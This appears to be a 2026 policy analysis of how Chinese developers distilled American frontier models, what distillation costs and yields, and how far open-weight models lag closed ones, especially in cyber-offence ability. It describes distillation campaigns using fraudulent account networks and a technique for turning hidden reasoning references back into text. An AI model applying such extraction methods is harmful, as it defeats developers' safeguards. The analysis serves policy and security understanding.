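*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, includes the most informative comparison. The company trained two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba base model with 32 billion parameters. It trained one using only reinforcement learning, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, coding and science problems. It trained the other only on 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions.

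In *s1*, a Stanford-led team (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tried to find out how few examples are enough. They collected 59,029 difficult questions and obtained a worked solution to each from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that Qwen models could already answer, then picked 1,000 covering 50 subjects. Fine-tuning an instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-32B on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about $28 at $4 per chip-hour. During testing, they added the word "Wait" whenever the fine-tuned model was about to end its reasoning early, to make it continue.

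The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. AIME is an American mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
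| Qwen2.5-32B trained on R1's solutions | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before s1 training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 | not reported |
| s1, trained on 1,000 Gemini solutions | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 | not reported |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the teacher | 60.0 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

DeepSeek's distilled student beat the version trained by reinforcement learning on every test, by 26 points on AIME and 17 on programming. It was also much cheaper to train. At the chip prices used for fine-tuning above, one pass through 4 billion tokens costs about $2,600 for a model of this size. The teacher was the expensive part. DeepSeek noted that surpassing existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

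The s1 result is striking but easy to overstate, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. s1 solved 17, its teacher 18 and the original model 8. The researchers also bought solutions to all 59,029 questions before selecting the 1,000 training examples. Choosing 1,000 at random gave a much worse student.

Only 53.6 percent of the solutions s1 learned from were correct, by the researchers' own check. Because s1 improved so much on examples that were wrong almost half the time, it probably already had most of the mathematics and learned a way of working, such as trying a second approach and checking the result. This would explain why distillation improved Qwen2.5 in 2025 so much more than LLaMA in 2023. Alibaba had trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, against about 1 trillion for the smaller LLaMA models, and the students built from Qwen2.5 were trained on long solutions instead of short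 answers.

Distillation can also add to what the base model knows. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues found that base models given enough attempts often catch up with versions trained by reinforcement learning. But when they tested DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, its base model did not catch up, and they concluded that the student had learned new patterns of reasoning from R1. So a rival whose own model almost never completes a task, and therefore gains nothing from reinforcement learning, may be able to get started by training it on a stronger model's solutions.

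### The strongest students of 2026

No developer seems to have published a comparison like DeepSeek's for a frontier model of 2026. American accusers say some developers trained strong models partly on Claude's answers, but nobody outside those companies can say how good the models would have been without those answers.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the most important case. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Developers choose which benchmarks to publish, but K3 also came third on an independent index, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If K3 was trained on Claude's answers, it overtook one version of the model it copied and came fairly close to the next. However, K3 fell well short of the leading American models on the British and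 American governments' simulated attack on a company network.

In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House said that models built by unauthorised distillation do not match the original's full performance and only appear comparable "on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always held, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. A student model can outperform its teacher because its developer can combine several teachers, add its own data and then use reinforcement learning. Interconnects points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once better than the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus.

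### Where students still fall short

The size of the student model matters a great deal. DeepSeek also trained smaller students on R1's solutions, and Epoch AI compares their scores. On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6 percent, the 7-billion-parameter student 55.5 and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, 28.9. On a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, where guessing would give 25 percent, the smallest scored only 33.8. A rival therefore cannot transfer a frontier model's abilities to just any small model.

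Distilled models also tend to do well on popular tests and less well elsewhere. OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. A model can learn a method from a few billion tokens of solutions, but those tokens contain only a small fraction of the facts that a model learns from trillions of tokens in pre-training.

A student model trained on a teacher's text can struggle with long tasks because the text covers only situations the teacher got into, and the teacher rarely makes the student's mistakes. Suppose the student has a 1 percent chance at each step of doing something the teacher would never have done. Over 100 steps, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, and the training text contains few examples of how to recover.

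The remedy is to let the student practise on its own attempts, so developers still need reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the largest gains now come from this stage, and that another model's answers mainly help a developer begin it. Generating the student's attempts takes most of the computing power, and text from Claude cannot replace them. The attempts also require realistic practice tasks and reliable ways to check the results, though a teacher can help write both.

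Training on more of a teacher model's answers doesn't always improve the student model. Interconnects reports that researchers have seen many cases where a particular teacher's answers made the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

### The campaigns against American models

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that ran large networks of accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic said it traced the traffic to the three companies using internet addresses, payment patterns and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles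 of senior Moonshot employees.

The companies seem to have used Claude in all the ways described above. DeepSeek had it grade answers, and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and using software tools. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to the new model. If rivals can copy an advantage by querying the model, that advantage may therefore start to shrink on the day of release.

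Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reported distillation in February. According to Lawfare, Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

By September, the numbers had grown more than tenfold. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the new campaigns, which it attributes to the companies with high confidence:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
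|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none reported | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count given |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | none reported | 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | none reported | 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and used the results to train three generations of its Qwen models. Claude's full reasoning was hidden, but each answer came with a coded reference to it. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text.

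Anthropic also reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers. Their exchange totals are hard to interpret because Anthropic does not say how many of those exchanges the companies saved for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

Two days before Anthropic's September report, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China's commerce ministry said the accusation had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

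Parts of the agencies' account are inconsistent. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before any of those three models came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025. They also list gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download, among the models Moonshot used for training.

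The agencies' claim that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3 also needs some caution. Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for more than half of the five weeks before Moonshot announced K3 on July 16. According to Anthropic, most of the customer requests that Moonshot passed on to Claude went to Opus, and the only attempt to extract data from Fable that it describes was by Z.ai. Moonshot may still have used Fable 5 late in training, but Opus was probably the more important source of training data.

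Chinese documents provide evidence independent of American accusations. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 Chinese and English examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages. Reuters found that Chinese companies had since built software to automate the process, and that government documents encourage distillation but don't tell anyone to distil American models.

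These documents show that the practice is common and often done openly. But most of the examples involve giving a smaller model a particular skill, so they provide little evidence of how much distillation contributed to China's best models.

### What a campaign costs

Anthropic has not said how long the exchanges were or what the companies paid, but a rough estimate of the cost is possible for the 16 million exchanges it reported in February. Interconnects suggests 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or 160 to 400 billion tokens in total. Anthropic charged about $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Opus in early 2026. If the companies paid those prices, and if four fifths of the tokens were input, such as instructions and computer code, and one fifth was Claude's output, the average price was 0.8 × $5 + 0.2 × $25 = $9 per million tokens. The whole collection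 would then have cost $1.4 million to $3.6 million.

If all the tokens were output, the cost would rise to $4 million to $10 million. The real cost could also be much lower, because resellers used stolen cards and access keys, and the American agencies say Chinese companies shared flat-rate subscriptions among teams of developers. Under the first set of assumptions, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost $14 million to $34 million at list prices.

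Training on the text is cheap by comparison. One pass over 160 billion tokens with a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token would cost about $100,000 at the chip prices used earlier. Paying people ten cents a word to write the 32 billion tokens of output in the smaller estimate would cost $2.4 billion.

A few million dollars covers only the answers, so it is not directly comparable with the hundreds of millions that a leading model costs to develop. The company still has to pay for its base model, its reinforcement learning and its failed experiments, and for people to work out which answers are worth using.

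### How much of China's progress distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The official was defending an American complaint that had already come up in talks with Chinese regulators, while people close to the developers have a reason to credit their engineers.

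The American agencies go further than the official and call distillation "the core" of the companies' strategy, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, draws on Chinese research papers to call distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models. The companies' use of thousands of fake accounts suggests that they value the data, but they might go to the same trouble for data they could have produced themselves at greater cost.

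Anthropic also has a stake in the answer, because it competes with these companies and supports controls on chips. It argued in February that people who don't know about distillation wrongly take China's rapid progress as proof that export controls don't work. Critics saw some irony in the complaint. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. These are reasons to trust Anthropic's conclusions less than the traffic counts behind them, but they don't show that the counts are wrong.

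DeepSeek is the best-known Chinese developer, but it had by far the smallest total in February, less than 1 percent of the 16 million exchanges. Lambert judged in Interconnects that 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to its next model. Volume alone can be misleading, since 1,000 examples were enough to greatly improve one skill in the s1 experiment. But that result may not apply to DeepSeek, because s1's base model nearly had the skill before training, while DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model.

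The July figure weakens the argument based on DeepSeek's small volume of exchanges. At 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days, DeepSeek would have passed its February total in about four hours, though many of the exchanges may have been customers' requests that it never used for training. But the July exchanges came a year and a half after R1 made the company famous. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training R1 on reasoning from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately train its base model on OpenAI's answers, though web pages in the training data contained many of them. R1-Zero, the early version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning without worked solutions, is good evidence that DeepSeek could have built a reasoning model without a teacher model.

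Differences between companies also suggest that distillation is only part of the explanation. MiniMax had collected almost four times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot by February, yet Moonshot released the stronger model in July. This comparison is crude, because Anthropic sees only traffic to Claude and the companies may also have trained on other models' answers.

Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power, and that the Chinese companies have roughly a tenth of the leaders' computing power. On a logarithmic scale, a threefold reduction in the computing power needed would make up for about half of that tenfold gap (log 3 / log 10 is 0.48), and a fivefold reduction would make up for about 70 percent. On these figures, distillation could well be the largest single reason that Chinese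 companies are as close as they are, but they would still need large improvements from somewhere else, so the official and the people who contradicted him may both be right.

It is also unclear how much the companies would lose if they could no longer distil. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, by a commentator who visited most of the leading Chinese developers in 2026, describes distillation as a shortcut around a shortage of good training data. American developers buy this data from firms that pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and China has no comparable industry. One Chinese team had tried local suppliers and found the quality poor. The commentator expects an industry to grow in China if companies need it, so losing access to American models would be a temporary setback.

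He also expected the setback to be worst for independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, because companies like Alibaba can draw on data from their other businesses. Anthropic later reported that Alibaba had run the largest campaign of all. Alibaba wanted long, careful solutions to difficult programming problems, and its many shopping and payment records evidently did not provide enough of them. The Zyphra researcher agrees that Chinese experts could write such solutions, but says Chinese companies prefer to distil, as his own does, because it is vastly cheaper. Replacing the answers if they were cut off would then cost Chinese developers money and take some months of work, and they would first have to find the experts.

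## How fast others reach the same ability

The fourth premise of the case against controls is that other developers reach the same level of ability within months, partly because training a model to a given level gets cheaper every year. By a simple calculation, a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power should trail them by about a year. Measurements in 2026 put the best open-weight models only three to seven months behind the best closed models on the market, but the measurements leave out the strongest closed models, which developers have not released.

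### How quickly training gets cheaper

Algorithmic progress comes from many changes, such as better training text, architectures that use only part of the model for each token, and more efficient reinforcement learning. Measuring it means comparing old models with new ones, but researchers rarely run both on the same tests. Almost nobody runs a 2023 model on 2026 tests, and current models answer nearly every question on the 2023 tests correctly.

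Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting models and tests on a single scale. They assumed that model m's score on benchmark b follows

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise on that benchmark, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The researchers can compare two models that never took the same test if each shares some tests with other models. They then compared how much compute developers had needed to reach the same capability in different years, and estimated that the amount falls about sixfold a year.

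An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), estimated a slower rate, with the compute needed to reach the same performance halving about every eight months. The table applies both rates to a $100 million training run, assuming constant chip prices.

| Time since the original run | Cost if compute falls sixfold a year | Cost if compute halves every eight months |
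|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $41 million | $59 million |
| 1 year | $17 million | $35 million |
| 2 years | $2.8 million | $12.5 million |
| Time for a tenfold fall | 15 months | 27 months |

Real models show the same pattern. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, uses this kind of common scale. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, and the March 2023 version scores 126 on the index. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took a fifth as many operations and scores 146.

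A follower can need much less training compute than the general rate of progress suggests. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 on the same index, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute is 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Less than six months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 and took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, or one-eleventh as many. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, it would have fallen by a factor of only 2.3 over that period. The rest of the difference could come from distillation, errors in the estimates or less sparing use of compute by OpenAI.

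### Why the leaders gain too

Cheaper training helps everyone who trains models, including the leading company. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes between an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of capability, and a performance effect, which lets each developer get a better model from the compute it already has.

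Suppose a leader trains with 10^26 operations and a follower with 10^25, and a new method makes each operation six times as productive. The follower can now build a model that would have taken 6 × 10^25 operations before, which was more than it had. But the leader can now build one that would have taken 6 × 10^26, so it is still ahead by a factor of ten.

If both companies use the same methods, the follower's delay is easy to calculate:

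lag in years = ln R / ln G

R is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and G is how many times each company's effective compute grows in a year. If R is 10 and algorithmic progress alone increases effective compute sixfold a year, the follower lags by 15 months. If both companies also double their computing power every year, G is 12 and the lag falls to 11 months. Neither lag depends on how far the technology has advanced, so steady progress makes old capabilities cheaper to rebuild without bringing the follower closer to the leader.

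Epoch AI roughly estimates that Chinese companies have a tenth of the leaders' computing power, which makes R 10 before distillation. If distillation cuts the compute they need threefold, R is effectively 3.3 and the lag is about six months. With a fivefold cut, the lag is about three months. These figures are close to measured lags, but the inputs are so uncertain that the match may be partly luck.

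The formula also assumes that new methods reach everyone at once. If the leader keeps its methods secret, it will stay ahead longer. The lag shortens when a follower copies a method already known to work, because it avoids the failed experiments.

Pilz, Heim and Brown expect the developers with the most compute to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and suggest that governments prepare defences before others catch up. They also point out that better performance stops mattering for some tasks. Once an open model can write phishing emails that fool most people, a fraudster gains little from a better model, however far ahead the leading developer is.

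### What DeepSeek's costs leave out

People who think catching up is cheap often cite DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3. DeepSeek calculated it in its December 2024 technical report by pricing 2.788 million hours of training on Nvidia H800 chips at $2 an hour. The H800 is a version of the H100 made to comply with American export rules. On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, that much training takes about 57 days.

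DeepSeek wrote that the figure leaves out its earlier research and its experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries. The hourly price applies only if a company can rent the chips when it wants them. Buying 2,048 of them at around $30,000 each would cost about $60 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on chips in its history. The $294,000 figure for R1 covers only the additional training.

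Even so, $5.6 million is a believable price for the final run, and roughly what one would expect. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, and over that time the two rates in the table would have cut GPT-4's reported cost of $78 million to between $3 million and $13 million. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek did somewhat better than the slower trend.

The $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3 shows how little a rival that already has chips, data and an experienced team has to spend on one more model, but not that a newcomer could build V3 for that amount.

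### How far behind open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index designed for comparing models over time, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

On December 3, 2026, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points, and the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier, a lag of about three months. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. An American company that had to give up Chinese open models would therefore fall about three months further behind.

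Other groups have measured particular abilities. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a version of Epoch AI's index made up of cybersecurity tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the institute's own hacking tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several more results, including one for understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

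| Measured by | Ability | Date | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |

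Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind the October cybersecurity figure. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Claude Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the leading closed models had since reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind, but a longer lag on long tasks would make sense if open models are worse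 at sustained work. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

### Why the answers differ

The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out around the end of July, and about 190 days behind by the time K3.1 Pro replaced it. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and it has fallen another day behind every day since. A three-month lag measured a few weeks after a major open release is therefore nearer the bottom of the range than the middle.

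Raschka's method can also make a lag look short. Suppose one closed model scores 300 in January and the next scores 340 in July. An open model that scores 301 in August counts as one month behind, because no closed model scored at least 301 until July. But if it had scored 300, just one point lower, it would have counted as seven months behind, level with the January model.

For a policy meant to keep a particular capability from a rival, how long that capability stays exclusive matters more than how far the best open model is behind the frontier. By Raschka's method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, because OpenAI had released GPT-4o 71 days earlier. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* points out that open models had taken more than a year to replicate what GPT-4 could do. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so its level of ability stayed exclusive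 for about 16 months, until Llama 3.1 405B matched it.

The delay is also longer when it is measured as the time open models will need to match today's closed models, rather than the time since closed models were at the level open models have now reached. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponded to an average gap of 8 points on its index. According to Epoch AI, the closed frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, an open model would need about seven months to gain 8 points.

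The measured time to catch up can double depending on the choice of benchmarks. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, after 130 days. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, used different tests for the same period and found that R1 fell short. On their tests, open models did not catch up until an improved version of R1 came out in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

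### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, argue that open models catch up about twice as fast in each new era of AI as in the one before. They estimate that open models took roughly 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 months to match o1-preview, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the current era of AI agents.

Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the last one depends on which model is counted as the start of the era. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, and open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. If the era started with GPT-5.2, the time open models took would have fallen by less than a third from the previous era.

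Other sources also disagree on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it at nearly ten months when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and at about two to three and a half months since then. Epoch AI estimated three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity narrowed from between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025 to between 4 and 7 in July 2026. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that the cybersecurity lag had "broadly held" since July.

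Extrapolating from recent progress can give implausible results. Mozilla found that the length of the tasks that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in less than a year. That seems unlikely where the open models' developers rely partly on closed models' answers.

The lag is much shorter than it was in 2023. Since early 2025, most estimates have put it between two and ten months, and they do not show that it is still falling. Critics of export controls therefore have better evidence that the lag is short than that it is still shrinking.

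The gap between closed and open models could also grow again. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users, which developers of open models mostly don't get.

### Whether the tests reflect real ability

In spring 2026, the best open models were roughly four to six months behind the best closed models on public benchmarks, and eight to ten months behind on private ones whose questions developers can't easily obtain. Developers know which public benchmarks people watch and can build practice tasks that closely resemble them, which raises scores more than usefulness. All developers do this to some extent, but it matters more for open models because benchmark scores are their main advertisement.

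Experience with real work also favors closed models. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their combined benchmark, but they prefer Fable for their daily work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. No model was reliably good enough, but Mantell and Stewart report that closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding, while open models struggled even with those.

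Tests may also understate what open models can do. AISI did not tune its setup for them, and it says this probably lowered their performance slightly. Open models are also much cheaper to run. One long attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

Leaving price aside, the lag is probably longer than the general indexes suggest, perhaps six months or more for long and unfamiliar work. For hacking, where the tests are fairly close to what an attacker wants to do, the lag seems to be about four to seven months.

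### The models nobody outside has used

All these lags are counted from the day a closed model becomes public, when its developer may already have had it for months. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They guess that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the release of Fable 5. Raschka also acknowledges that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

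This hidden lead may be growing. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be safely released. If the companies kept those models internal, the best public models would stop improving and open developers would catch up with them, so the measured lag would fall to zero even as the companies' actual lead grew.

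Chinese developers have private models too. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model in October and published its weights in November. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3. Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks. The Chinese government could presumably ask for a model even earlier. The relevant lag for a control aimed at Beijing is therefore between private American models and private Chinese ones, and nobody has published a measurement of it.

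### If no weights ever leaked

Even if no employee sent model weights abroad, no hacker stole them and no company published a model the government wanted to control, a new capability would stay exclusive only until others developed the same capability themselves.

There is no public evidence that Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek caught up by using stolen American weights. The American security agencies accused them of taking the models' answers instead. The situation in 2026 is therefore already much like one in which weights cannot be stolen, and judging by the measured lags, a capability stays exclusive for between three and a little over seven months after its release.

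Claude Mythos Preview is the best case for checking how fast others reach the same ability, because Anthropic withheld the model from the public. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, and gave access only to trusted defenders of important software. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

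Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced. In the Anthropic analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that GLM-5.3 can also build complete exploits by itself, although Epoch AI's index places it a little below Mythos Preview. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2 from June, so the improvement came from two months of further training.

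Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November. AISI found that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. An open model had therefore clearly reached Mythos Preview's level within seven months of the announcement, near the low end of Amodei's range. The capability stayed exclusive for nearly nine months if we count from mid-February, when Anthropic may have finished training Mythos Preview.

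*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open models had already closed the gap. That claim was premature. The strongest open model at the time was GLM-5.2, and a downloadable model with Mythos-level hacking ability was still two to five months away.

Perfect security for model weights would therefore have changed little in 2026, because nobody is known to have breached the existing security. It still matters, because a thief who copied the Mythos weights on the day training ended could have had the capability up to nine months before anyone could download an equivalent. Requiring an export licence does not stop theft. It delays others further only when a developer would otherwise have sent its weights abroad or published them, and the developers of the strongest closed models had no plans to do either.

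Restricting access to a model's answers as well as its weights would probably delay followers more. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute that couldn't distill the leader's answers would be about 11 to 15 months behind, by the earlier formula. But a developer can't sell a model while withholding its answers from everyone.

### What a few months are worth

In cybersecurity, a head start lets defenders look for flaws with a better tool than attackers have, which is why AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders who had Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable open models arrived. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a jump in published vulnerabilities after the Mythos announcement, so defenders seem to have used the time.

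Finding a flaw protects users only after someone writes a fix and they install it. If half of the machines that still have a flaw got the fix every two months, 35 percent would still be vulnerable after three months and 9 percent after seven. The difference between the shortest and longest measured lags would then matter a great deal. Neither delay would help secure an old router that nobody updates.

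A head start helps less when fixing a flaw reveals it to attackers. Firefox's developers publish code changes before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study a change to work out which flaw it fixes. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, had GLM-5.3 do this for six Firefox releases. It produced a working exploit each time, for about $1,000. One exploit could take files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious website. Firefox has over 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

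Keeping the model from attackers for six more months would have postponed this problem but not reduced it, because there will always be new fixes for them to study. The remedy is to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Defenders could use a delay to build faster update systems, which would still help after the delay ended.

The delay before others reached Mythos-level hacking ability ended in autumn 2026. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents since September, according to CyberScoop. Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to hosted ones. The rise began shortly after GLM-5.3's weights came out, which suggests that their release contributed, but the use of resold access shows that open weights were only part of the cause.

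Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, gives the best-argued case that the delay was worth little. Writing about a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw few signs of harm and concluded that if Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected that a leak would have accelerated attacks without suddenly changing the kind of risk. A run of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software followed, which people called "Black October". At the end of the month, Lambert largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

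Lambert is right that the worst predictions had not come true, but that doesn't quite show what would have happened if attackers had got Mythos Preview in April, on the same day as defenders. By October, defenders had had the model for six months and had found thousands of flaws with it. Attackers with the same access would have been looking for those flaws at the same time, so some of the calm Lambert observed in September may have resulted from the defenders' head start.

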